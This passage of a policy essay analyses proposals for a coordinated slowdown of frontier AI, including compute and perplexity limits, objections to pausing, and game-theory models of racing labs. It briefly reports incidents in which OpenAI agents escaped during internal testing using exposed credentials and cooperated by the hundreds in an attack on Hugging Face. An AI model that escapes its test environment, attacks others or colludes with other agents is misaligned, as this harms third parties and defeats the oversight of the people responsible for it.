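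This method is good at catching one enormous training run, but it doesn't measure how efficiently a company used its chips. If researchers found a way to train models with half as many operations, a company could stay under the limit and still build a model that would have needed twice the limit a year earlier. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks such gains account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. As AI gets better at finding these gains, limits on computing power would miss more of the progress that matters.

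Companies could also mislabel what their chips are doing. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, and much of the computing goes into producing the attempts. From outside, this can look much like a model answering customers' questions. An embedded evaluator could check the company's internal records, but a report listing only total computing use would not distinguish training from customer use.

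### Measuring how well a model predicts

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (late 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs set common limits based partly on a different measure, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. A base model, the product of pretraining, reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Perplexity is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next.

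Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

N is the number of tokens in the passage, and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If a passage has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50% and 25%, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2, or 1.04. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score zero.

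OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He also expects today's ways of checking alignment to work less well at that level. He wants labs to agree on a limit and stay within it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. Altman hoped the field could agree to common limits. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that Pachocki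 had not named a first limit or a date.

The measure has an advantage over counting chips because a base model's score improves whether its developer used more computing power, found a cleverer method or got the method from an AI. A lab can also track the score during pretraining, so it could stop before reaching the limit.

But perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite coming almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI taught its models to reason at length, which made them much more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower perplexity, and he would combine the limit with other measurements.

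Scores are also hard to compare between companies because labs use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats a phrase as four tokens and another treats it as two, the second has to predict more text with each token and will tend to score worse per token, even if it predicts the whole phrase equally well. Microsoft could report that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 only because OpenAI let it use the same test and both companies divide text in the same way. Suleyman suggested measuring error per byte of text, which would remove the token problem but still require a shared test.

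Companies could easily cheat on a shared test if they had the text in advance, because a model trained on it would predict it very well. A company trying to stay within a limit would want a worse score, and could get one by testing a weaker version of its model. Embedded evaluators could keep the text secret and choose which version to test. Records of computing power could help them find a large model that the company had not submitted.

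A more basic uncertainty is where to set the limit. No model can reach a score of zero, because some text is unpredictable, but nobody knows how close a model can get. Pachocki expects that, near the lowest possible score, smaller improvements will come with larger jumps in intelligence. Companies that set the limit slightly too low might allow most of the change they feared.

Anthropic had not published comparable figures when Mowshowitz urged it to do so. He thought securities law might be the reason, because Anthropic's IPO had put it in a quiet period until 14 December. During a quiet period, companies have to be careful about what they tell investors.

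## The case against a slowdown

Some people would oppose a joint limit even if every company could measure it and prove it had complied. A few think the danger is imaginary. Others accept that AI is risky but expect a slowdown to leave people poorer, less free or less safe. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, suspected that Amodei wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals.

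### Many developers instead of one

In *Plural AI* (2026), Ramez Naam calls concentrated power the greatest risk. Naam is a computer scientist and science fiction writer who worked at Microsoft for thirteen years. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up with family stories about a government that routinely lied.

Naam's *Two AI futures to choose from* contrasts two ways of making powerful AI safe. In a "Singleton" world, one immensely powerful system protects everybody because trustworthy people happened to build it first. In a "Plural" world, almost everyone has access to powerful AI from many developers, who check one another. A flaw in a system that everybody depends on can harm everybody, but if there are several systems, another company's AI may catch it. Naam would like developers to test each other's models for this reason.

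Broad access also lets people find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Naam expects cyberattacks to get worse in the near term, because attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders, but he thinks defenders have the advantage in the long run. He also doesn't expect one company to take over the market, because customers can easily switch between models.

One argument against a slowdown compares AI to the printing press rather than to nuclear weapons. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that presses could spread serious evils and concluded that the Church had to control them. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, acknowledges that there really were many Soviet spies, but warns that people have long used threats, including real ones, as an excuse to take away others' freedoms. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that an organisation in sole control of advanced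 AI could impose its values permanently, and that ruthless people would compete to run it.

Biological attacks are a difficult case for Naam's argument. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes Amodei's point that a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders must organise detection, vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. Giving everyone the same AI would not give attackers and defenders an equal chance. The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence against his argument. Hundreds of agents cooperated instead of checking one another, but they all came from OpenAI, so the attack didn't test whether one company's AI would catch another's.

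Naam's argument is also stronger against a monopoly than against a slowdown, because if five companies each wait three months, there are still five companies. An unrestrained race might be more likely to leave a single winner, if recursive self-improvement lets the leader pull away from the others. His objection applies more strongly to Plan C, in which a careful company tries to build a decisive lead.

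Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. His disagreement with Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction above 10%, is therefore mainly about whether that risk exists. But Naam also puts the burden of proof on people who want tighter control, and asks them for extremely strong evidence rather than hypotheticals. By the time anyone could prove that a model was able to kill everybody, the model would exist, and other companies might be close to building their own. Anyone who wants to stop before then has to act on weaker evidence, such as dangerous behaviour in tests.

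### Protecting the companies in front

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry turns the rules that govern it to its own advantage. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, and The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* discusses Amodei's plan in light of his theory. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares capture in AI to established drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generic drugs never reach the market. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are the generic drugs in this comparison.

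Safety rules can easily have this effect even if nobody intends it. Suppose every new model needs an audit that costs $20 million. Anthropic earned that much about every five hours in the first half of 2026. A start-up that had raised $100 million would have to spend a fifth of it on a single audit.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, said the public should be deeply suspicious of AI companies that ask for new rules and for exemptions from competition law at the same time (Mediafax, *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI*).

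Anthropic does have a motive, but a rule that suits Anthropic could still be a good rule. Legislators could require the expensive tests only for models above a certain capability level, so that most start-ups would never face them. A pause that binds only the leading companies would also do little to protect them, because newcomers could use the time to catch up. The pause would become a threat to newcomers if the leaders then persuaded a government to stop everyone else.

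Open models are harder to fit into a slowdown because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, whereas a company that sells access to a model can withdraw it. A rule meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would therefore have to restrict open models once they became powerful enough. Supporters of restraint should admit that this would be a loss for researchers and small companies. Naam points out that keeping models closed doesn't prevent misuse, since many attackers now trick commercial models into ignoring their safeguards.

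### The race with China

Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he also thought winning would help address the risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed into regulation, "we will lose the race to China".

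Opponents of a slowdown argue that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the United States will give up some of its lead and get nothing in return, and the most powerful AI may end up under the control of an authoritarian government. The Straits Times reported that the Chinese government had rejected a slowdown and that its safety rules were not meant to check companies such as DeepSeek.

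The administration did not object to a company slowing down by itself. Sacks told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. This doesn't fit very well with the argument about China, because a voluntary three-month delay reduces the country's lead as much as a compulsory one. The government also accepted some delay itself when it banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks in June because it feared that users could get round the models' safeguards against cyberattacks.

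Amodei wants to slow down without letting China overtake. Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and already have a substantial advantage in computing power, which they should not squander.

The New Indian Express sees a tension between slowing down and widening that lead, and examines it through a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI. The preprint models a race between two players. Their choices depend on:

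- the gap between them
- how much the winner gains
- how much a loss of control would cost
- how uncertain they are that there is a prize to win

Both players may want to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and cutting its supply of chips does not have that effect. Giving Beijing evidence of what went wrong in American labs might therefore achieve more than export controls. These controls could still give the leader more time, even if they do not persuade the laggard.

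In the model, the more each side believes that the winner takes everything, the fewer agreements there are that both would keep. This is also a reason to be careful with slogans that encourage this belief.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small lead in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, we should assume that the United States will still control it. A country that reaches superintelligence first has not won if it loses control of it, so the argument for racing requires that alignment can keep up with the race, which Amodei doubts.

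### Benefits now and uncertain dangers later

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for treating AI as an ordinary, if very important, invention. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and are especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They think people will trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable with less important ones. They consider estimates of the chance of extinction too unreliable to guide policy. If AI is an ordinary technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm, partly by concentrating AI in a few hands. They would rather make society better at withstanding accidents and misuse.

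If AI speeds up medicine, delaying it could mean that people die of diseases that would otherwise have been cured. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still wants to slow its development.

A rough calculation shows why someone might choose that. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose, very generously, that powerful AI would prevent all these deaths and that a slowdown would delay it by a year. The slowdown would still save more lives on average if it cut the chance that everyone dies by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Hubinger's estimate of that chance is high enough for a cut of this size to be possible. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the calculation, because they don't think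 anyone can estimate either the danger or how much a slowdown would reduce it.

Events since Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay have weakened one part of their case. Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from a system that escapes during testing, before any customer has adopted it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But the agents used login credentials that somebody had left exposed, and OpenAI's staff had already dismissed an alarm. Better ordinary security might have stopped the agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor would probably point out.

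Uncertainty also makes it hard to know when to end a pause. One LessWrong commenter, replying to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, said it is just as hard to know when it is safe to continue. Some opponents fear that chips and new methods would accumulate during a pause, so models would leap ahead when it ended. Amodei's plan should reduce that danger, because training would continue.

A slowdown might also delay fewer benefits than its opponents fear. *Keep The Future Human* argues that people can get almost everything they want from AI tools without building general intelligence that they cannot control. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says that most of the July letter's signers want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents do, but want to avoid a far faster pace. Pacing would therefore delay fewer benefits than a long pause, which would postpone some cures.

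### Whether competition makes AI safer

Mark Zuckerberg's objection in September rested on companies' own incentives and had little to do with China. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him as saying that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace. In his view, customers will not want an agent that ignores their instructions, and a company whose product causes harm faces "significant liability". *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he expects trust and alignment to increasingly distinguish companies' AIs from one another. Insurers could add to the pressure by charging careless companies more. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on some of the same incentives, although he doesn't think they are enough.

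Zuckerberg's example was Muse, an agent that can send emails, book travel and buy things for its users. Meta delayed it for several months to work on safety and security, and didn't ask its rivals to wait. We have only Meta's account of its reasons, but it is believable, because a customer whose agent buys the wrong flight will notice immediately and may switch to a competitor.

Competition failed to prevent the Hugging Face attack, even though OpenAI already risked losing customers and being sued. Its agents attacked another company during an internal test, so OpenAI's customers had no product to reject until long after the mistake. Competition probably works best when a fault quickly harms the paying customer.

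Liability is also a poor deterrent against the worst outcomes. A company can lose no more than it owns, so its maximum loss is the same whether the damage is ten times its value or a thousand times. Insurers would struggle to price a disaster that has never happened, and no insurer could pay for a global one. When American companies began to build nuclear power stations, private insurers would not cover the largest possible accidents, so Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957. Mowshowitz has a different worry about the race to the top, that even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate.

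### Private agreements and public rules

Some of these objections apply to any effective slowdown. If a medical breakthrough is delayed by a year, as many people die whether the delay came from a law or a private agreement. The argument about China also applies to both laws and private agreements, unless Chinese companies join. Both objections are much weaker against a pause by a single company, since its American rivals can carry on.

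Naam's fear of concentrated power applies at least as much to governments as to companies, because a government can force everyone to obey. The danger would depend heavily on the rule, since requiring tests of large models gives officials less power than licensing a single developer. The objection about protecting incumbents applies to laws as well as private agreements, although legislators can write exemptions for small companies and hear from the people a law would affect.

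Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects specifically to the companies setting the pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and he thinks regulation can change what companies find profitable. But he doesn't think the industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of the winning company. Amodei's November proposals partly meet this objection, because a public authority could block a model that failed independent tests.

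The Trump administration preferred to leave the companies in charge. On 29 September Trump said that he and the heads of several AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). He welcomed what he called "tremendous self-policing".

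## Would rivals follow a company that stops?

If governments leave AI companies to regulate themselves, a company that wants to slow down has to guess how its rivals will respond. Economists study such choices with payoff tables, which show how well each side does under every combination of decisions. Suppose two labs, A and B, can each pause or race. The numbers below are invented. In each pair, A's payoff comes first, and higher is better.

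In a prisoner's dilemma, the best result for either lab is to race while the other pauses:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In an assurance game, racing against a lab that has paused is worth only 2, because a winner that skipped its safety work may be unable to control what it has built:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
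| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets one more point by racing than by pausing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they paused. In the assurance game, each lab does best by matching the other. If p is the chance that B pauses, A can expect 3p points from pausing and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from racing. Pausing is therefore better when p is more than one half.

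A company in a prisoner's dilemma won't follow a rival that stops, even if it is certain the rival has stopped. In an assurance game, it will follow once it thinks the rival is more likely than not to stay stopped. People who disagree about a slowdown are therefore partly disagreeing about which game AI companies are in.

### Which game the labs are playing

The answer depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be for the winner. Suppose a lab that wins alone has a 25% chance of losing control of its AI, an outcome worth 0. The prize falls from 4 to 3, and racing no longer beats a joint pause. If the chance is only 10%, the prize is 3.6 and the lab is still better off racing. But if losing control counts as −10, a 10% chance lowers the prize to 2.6, which makes this an assurance game. Two executives who agree on the probability could still see different games if one thinks the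 worst outcome is bankruptcy and the other thinks it is everyone's death.

Demis Hassabis seems to see an assurance game, since he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. In a prisoner's dilemma, he would do best by racing while the others paused. But in *Special Report*, Shapira complains that Sébastian Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind, mocked the idea of a coordinated slowdown with a meme, leaving outsiders unsure whether Hassabis speaks for the company. The same uncertainty would make it hard for a rival to estimate p, the probability that others would stop. According to Jacob Coxon, Anthropic's staff believe that nobody else will act responsibly. They could prefer a joint pause to anything else and still race, because they put p so low.

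### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five conditions that make it easier for companies to hold back together. The three worked at OpenAI at the time. They start from a general payoff table in which a company gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it alone defects and d if both defect. It should cooperate when

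p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

If a is greater than c, this means p must be greater than (d − b) ÷ [(a − c) + (d − b)]. In the assurance game above, that threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or one half. The table shows how each of the five conditions would help in that game, again with invented changes.

| Condition | Example | Pausing pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A thinks that B is more likely to pause | 50%, but p itself is higher |
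| Shared upside | A joint pause is worth 4, not 3 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Pausing alone is worth 0.5, not 0 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Racing against a pauser is worth 1.5, not 2 | 40% |
| Shared downside | Joint racing is worth 0.5, not 1 | 33% |

Many proposals for a slowdown would change one of these conditions. Embedded evaluators should raise trust. Geoffrey Irving suggests that a pausing lab move its researchers to alignment and products. This would reduce the lab's exposure, because it would keep improving what it sells. Liability for accidents makes racing less attractive, whether or not the other lab pauses.

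A close rival makes cooperation harder. If two labs are level, either can take the lead by breaking a joint pause, and each knows the other is tempted to. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on how valuable it is to be first. A company that comes second can sometimes copy the leader's research and learn from its experience in the market, and in some industries latecomers do better. If the same holds for AI, companies have less reason to race.

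Cooperation is also easier when companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the labs in the prisoner's dilemma agree to pause in every round, and each will race for ever if the other breaks the agreement. A lab that breaks it gets 4 once and then 1 in each later round, instead of 3 every time. It gains nothing by breaking the agreement if the chance of another round is always at least one third. Askell and colleagues point out that very fast progress could remove the incentive to cooperate by making the race more like a game played only once. Recursive self-improvement would therefore make agreements harder to keep when they mattered most.

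### A race in which safety costs speed

These tables leave out how far ahead a lab is and how careful it is while it races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both. In its model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

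A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If there are two teams and each knows the other's capability, a short calculation shows how careful the leader can afford to be:

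1. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability and s its level of safety. The follower can win only if it chooses a safety level below s − Δ.
2. If it chooses one just below that, it wins and can expect a payoff of about s − Δ.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, so the follower can expect (1 − e)s.
4. The follower therefore has no reason to cut its precautions and overtake as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s. This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

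The leader chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win, which is s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. The paper gives the same result. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The follower could overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be just under 0.2, and it can expect 0.2 from letting the leader win.

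The formula gives a rough idea of what resignations might do. If departures from the leading lab halve its lead to 0.1, its safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the departures also halve the follower's enmity to 0.25, safety returns to 0.4. So people who leave the front-runner can make up for the lost lead if they persuade its rival to care less about losing. Resignations at the follower widen the lead. If they doubled it from 0.2 to 0.4, the leader could raise its safety to 0.8.

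Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

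A leader that knows its rival is just behind has to cut precautions to stay in front. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, can expect to gain less from each cut, because the cut probably won't change who wins. Extra teams usually add to the danger because they narrow the gap between first and second place. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

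Later work supports the finding about the number of developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed, also in 2026, that splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The paper itself divides the pressure to race into impatience for profits, a disaster risk that falls partly on others, and the contest with rivals. Agreeing to pause together would mainly relieve the last of these, since an impatient company might still rush if it had no rivals.

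### When the leader puts safety first

The formula assumes that the leader insists on winning. If the leader instead commits to complete safety and accepts that it may lose, with the same lead and enmity, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.8 and has no reason to go lower. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%, although the follower wins.

A smaller step in the same direction makes disaster more likely. If the leader raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.5, the follower overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to about 70%. In this example, the leader has to go above 0.6 to make the world safer than it was at the start.

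This is encouraging for people who want the leading company to stop, but it holds only if there is one rival. If the leader drops out of a race among three, the formula applies to the two that remain. The new leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.1 if they are 0.05 apart, compared with 0.6 if they are 0.3 apart. People who urge OpenAI or Anthropic to stop should therefore care how close the other labs are to each other.

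The model shows why a close rival is dangerous, but nobody can confidently use its formula to estimate how dangerous one is among real labs. A lead of 0.2 means a fifth of the speed a team would lose by being completely safe, and we don't know how many months that is. The model also assumes one finishing line and the same enmity for every team, and it doesn't let teams make agreements or respond to each other over time.

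### A race in which companies can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing at full speed). A safety threshold rises steadily as alignment research and other preparations improve. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

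The outcome depends on how the effective hazard, a measure of the danger, compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed at which safety improves, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If g is ½, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

- Below 0.5, firms that start level at the safety threshold cannot sustain a slower pace, because each does better by racing.
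- Between 0.5 and 1, they may both race or both keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 1, a safe pace is sustainable and constant racing is not. The leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In the middle range, the firms again face an assurance game. In one example the hazard is 0.9, and a firm with a small lead slows to the speed at which safety is improving. If its rival catches up and then slows down too, both stay safe. If the rival never slows down, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That loss of only about 1.5% is enough to make a company race if it cares only about profit.

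In the version where both firms cooperate, the follower still races until it has caught up. A rival that continues at full speed in the first weeks of another company's pause may therefore be planning to join later, but observers could not tell until it had caught up.

In this model, faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patient firms all make a safe pace easier to sustain. But if safety has fallen too far behind, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for it to catch up would mean giving up too much. The model implies that companies should start slowing down before the gap gets large.

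Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm that should be going at half speed secretly races for three months, it gains a month and a half of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten that delay. In the 2013 model, information makes races more dangerous because teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives the leader a reason to cut its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond to cheating by racing, so the prospect of quick discovery deters cheating. An evaluator might get most of the benefit and avoid the harm by telling rivals only that a lab has kept within an agreed limit, not how close they are to it in the race.

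The model has only two firms, and safety improves at the same speed whatever they do. A real lab that paused could move people into alignment research and perhaps make safety improve faster. The firms in the model also care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a safe pace would be easier to sustain if the firms cared about the harm to everyone else.

### Are conditional promises easier than pausing?

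A promise to pause if the rival also pauses seems to solve the problem of trust. In the assurance game, a lab that thinks its rival has a 30% chance of pausing expects a payoff of 0.9 from pausing and 1.3 from racing, so it races. But it can safely make the conditional promise, because it gets 3 if the rival joins and avoids the 0 it would get from pausing alone. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both labs would gain from enforceable promises.

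Irving denies that companies will find a conditional promise strictly easier to make than a decision to pause. The promise commits them to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing and why, which he thinks companies rarely do. Suppose an evaluator reports that a rival has paused, and such reports are right 80% of the time. In the assurance game, pausing is then worth 2.4 and racing 1.8, so the company should pause. But its chief executive would have to tell investors that it has stopped its largest training run because of what a competitor is probably doing in secret.

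The pauses of 2026 are consistent with this. Rodriguez recounts that OpenAI paused its biggest training run after discovering that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Anthropic held back Mythos because of what that model could do. Both companies were responding to something they had learned about their own systems, and no frontier lab seems to have stopped because it concluded that a rival had stopped.

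Yet companies do base some decisions on what their rivals do. Anthropic and OpenAI both leave themselves room to relax their precautions if a competitor releases a risky model first. These conditions are much easier to apply than the ones Irving has in mind, because anyone can see that a competitor has released a model. So Irving is right about promises to stop on uncertain evidence, but companies are quite willing to adopt conditions that let them continue, which is probably what they would like to do anyway.

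His own proposal doesn't completely avoid the difficulty. A company that pauses alone and resumes if nobody joins still has to judge whether anybody has joined. Because the company defines the pause for itself, its rivals may not know what they would have to match. But the company has already stopped by the time it has to judge. Even if the evidence is unclear, the world has gained a few weeks, whereas a conditional pause might never have started.

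### How close the rivals are

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing states, where the size of the gap between them gives each a different incentive. The front-runner may pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. Among AI companies, the front-runner's position doesn't look very strong, since Amodei estimates that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and OpenAI is tied with Anthropic on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

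Two companies' models can have equal scores even if one is better at research and the other at conversation. The scores also don't cover models that a lab has not yet shown to anyone. To convert a difference in scores into months, we divide it by the recent rate of progress. A two-point lead is worth two months if the best score rises by one point a month, but one month if it rises by two.

The gaps also change quickly. Amodei believed Anthropic was several months ahead when it held back Mythos early in the year. By late autumn OpenAI had caught up on the index. If its rivals kept working, a company with a three-month lead could take at most two six-week pauses without falling behind, and fewer if restarting took time.

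If Amodei is right that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, a joint six-month American pause would use up half to all of that lead. He has a stake in the question because he wants tighter controls on chip exports, and his range is too wide to determine whether a six-month pause would be safe. People could also keep modifying open models they had already downloaded during the pause.

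### What rivals did when a company held back

If Anthropic lost much of its lead by withholding Mythos, as Amodei believes, its competitors kept working while it waited. This is weak evidence about a real pause, because Anthropic delayed a release without asking anyone to stop training. The claim also comes from Anthropic itself, which wants credit for the sacrifice.

AI companies almost never pause, according to Rodriguez, but OpenAI did for a few weeks in August to tighten security and allow more safety tests. No rival seems to have announced a pause in response. However, OpenAI had stopped to deal with its own model and hadn't invited other companies to join it.

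In September Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that this is unlikely to be enough, because scientists may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where researchers dealt with the risks of new DNA technologies, with Boeing's 737 Max. Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus and hid the aircraft's limitations, which cost lives. Armstrong and colleagues would expect a follower to behave this way, and Boeing did so in an industry with much stricter safety rules than AI has.

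No rival seems to have matched Anthropic's November delay of pretraining in the days after Amodei announced it. Rivals have followed Anthropic when they had to give up less. They wrote similar safety frameworks, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, but neither step required them to stop a training run. These steps suggest that companies will copy a practice that improves their reputation, but they don't show whether a company would give up several months of progress.

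A rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic would also have to interpret some conflicting behaviour. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and its abandoned commitment to stop alone if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied by listing costly things Anthropic had done for safety or on principle, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that Anthropic sincerely cares about safety and is also preparing to race as fast as it can.

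This makes it hard to argue that rivals will follow automatically. It doesn't show that they would refuse a serious invitation, since none of these pauses came with a request that named the other labs and a promise to keep pausing if they joined. A few weeks may also be too short to judge, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model even a cooperative follower would use that time to catch up. Anthropic will decide in January whether to extend its delay. If a rival stops a large training run before then and cites Anthropic's delay as the reason, that will be the first clear case in this dispute of one frontier lab following another into a pause.

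## Have AI companies kept their shared promises?

A lab that paused could ask its rivals to promise to join it, but it would have to judge how far to believe them, perhaps starting with their record on earlier promises. AI companies have made safety promises since 2018, some of them jointly, and a few would have required a company to stop work or step aside.

### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

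In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did, and to start helping that project. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage before AGI would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited this clause as one of the ways it had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

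In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was the obvious candidate for OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping. Its founders had left OpenAI over safety, it had Mythos, and Amodei believed it was several months ahead. OpenAI kept competing and had caught up by late autumn. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because it could say that AGI was still too far off, that a few months' lead was too small to matter, or that Anthropic did not share its values. The clause would also let two companies that are level compete all the way to AGI without either having to help the other.

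In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), that makes no such promise. Altman wrote only that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn its charter, and its *Safety* page still linked to the charter in November. The old clause fits awkwardly with the new principles, because Altman wants to keep power over AI out of a few hands and joining forces with the leading project would concentrate it.

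### The White House commitments of 2023

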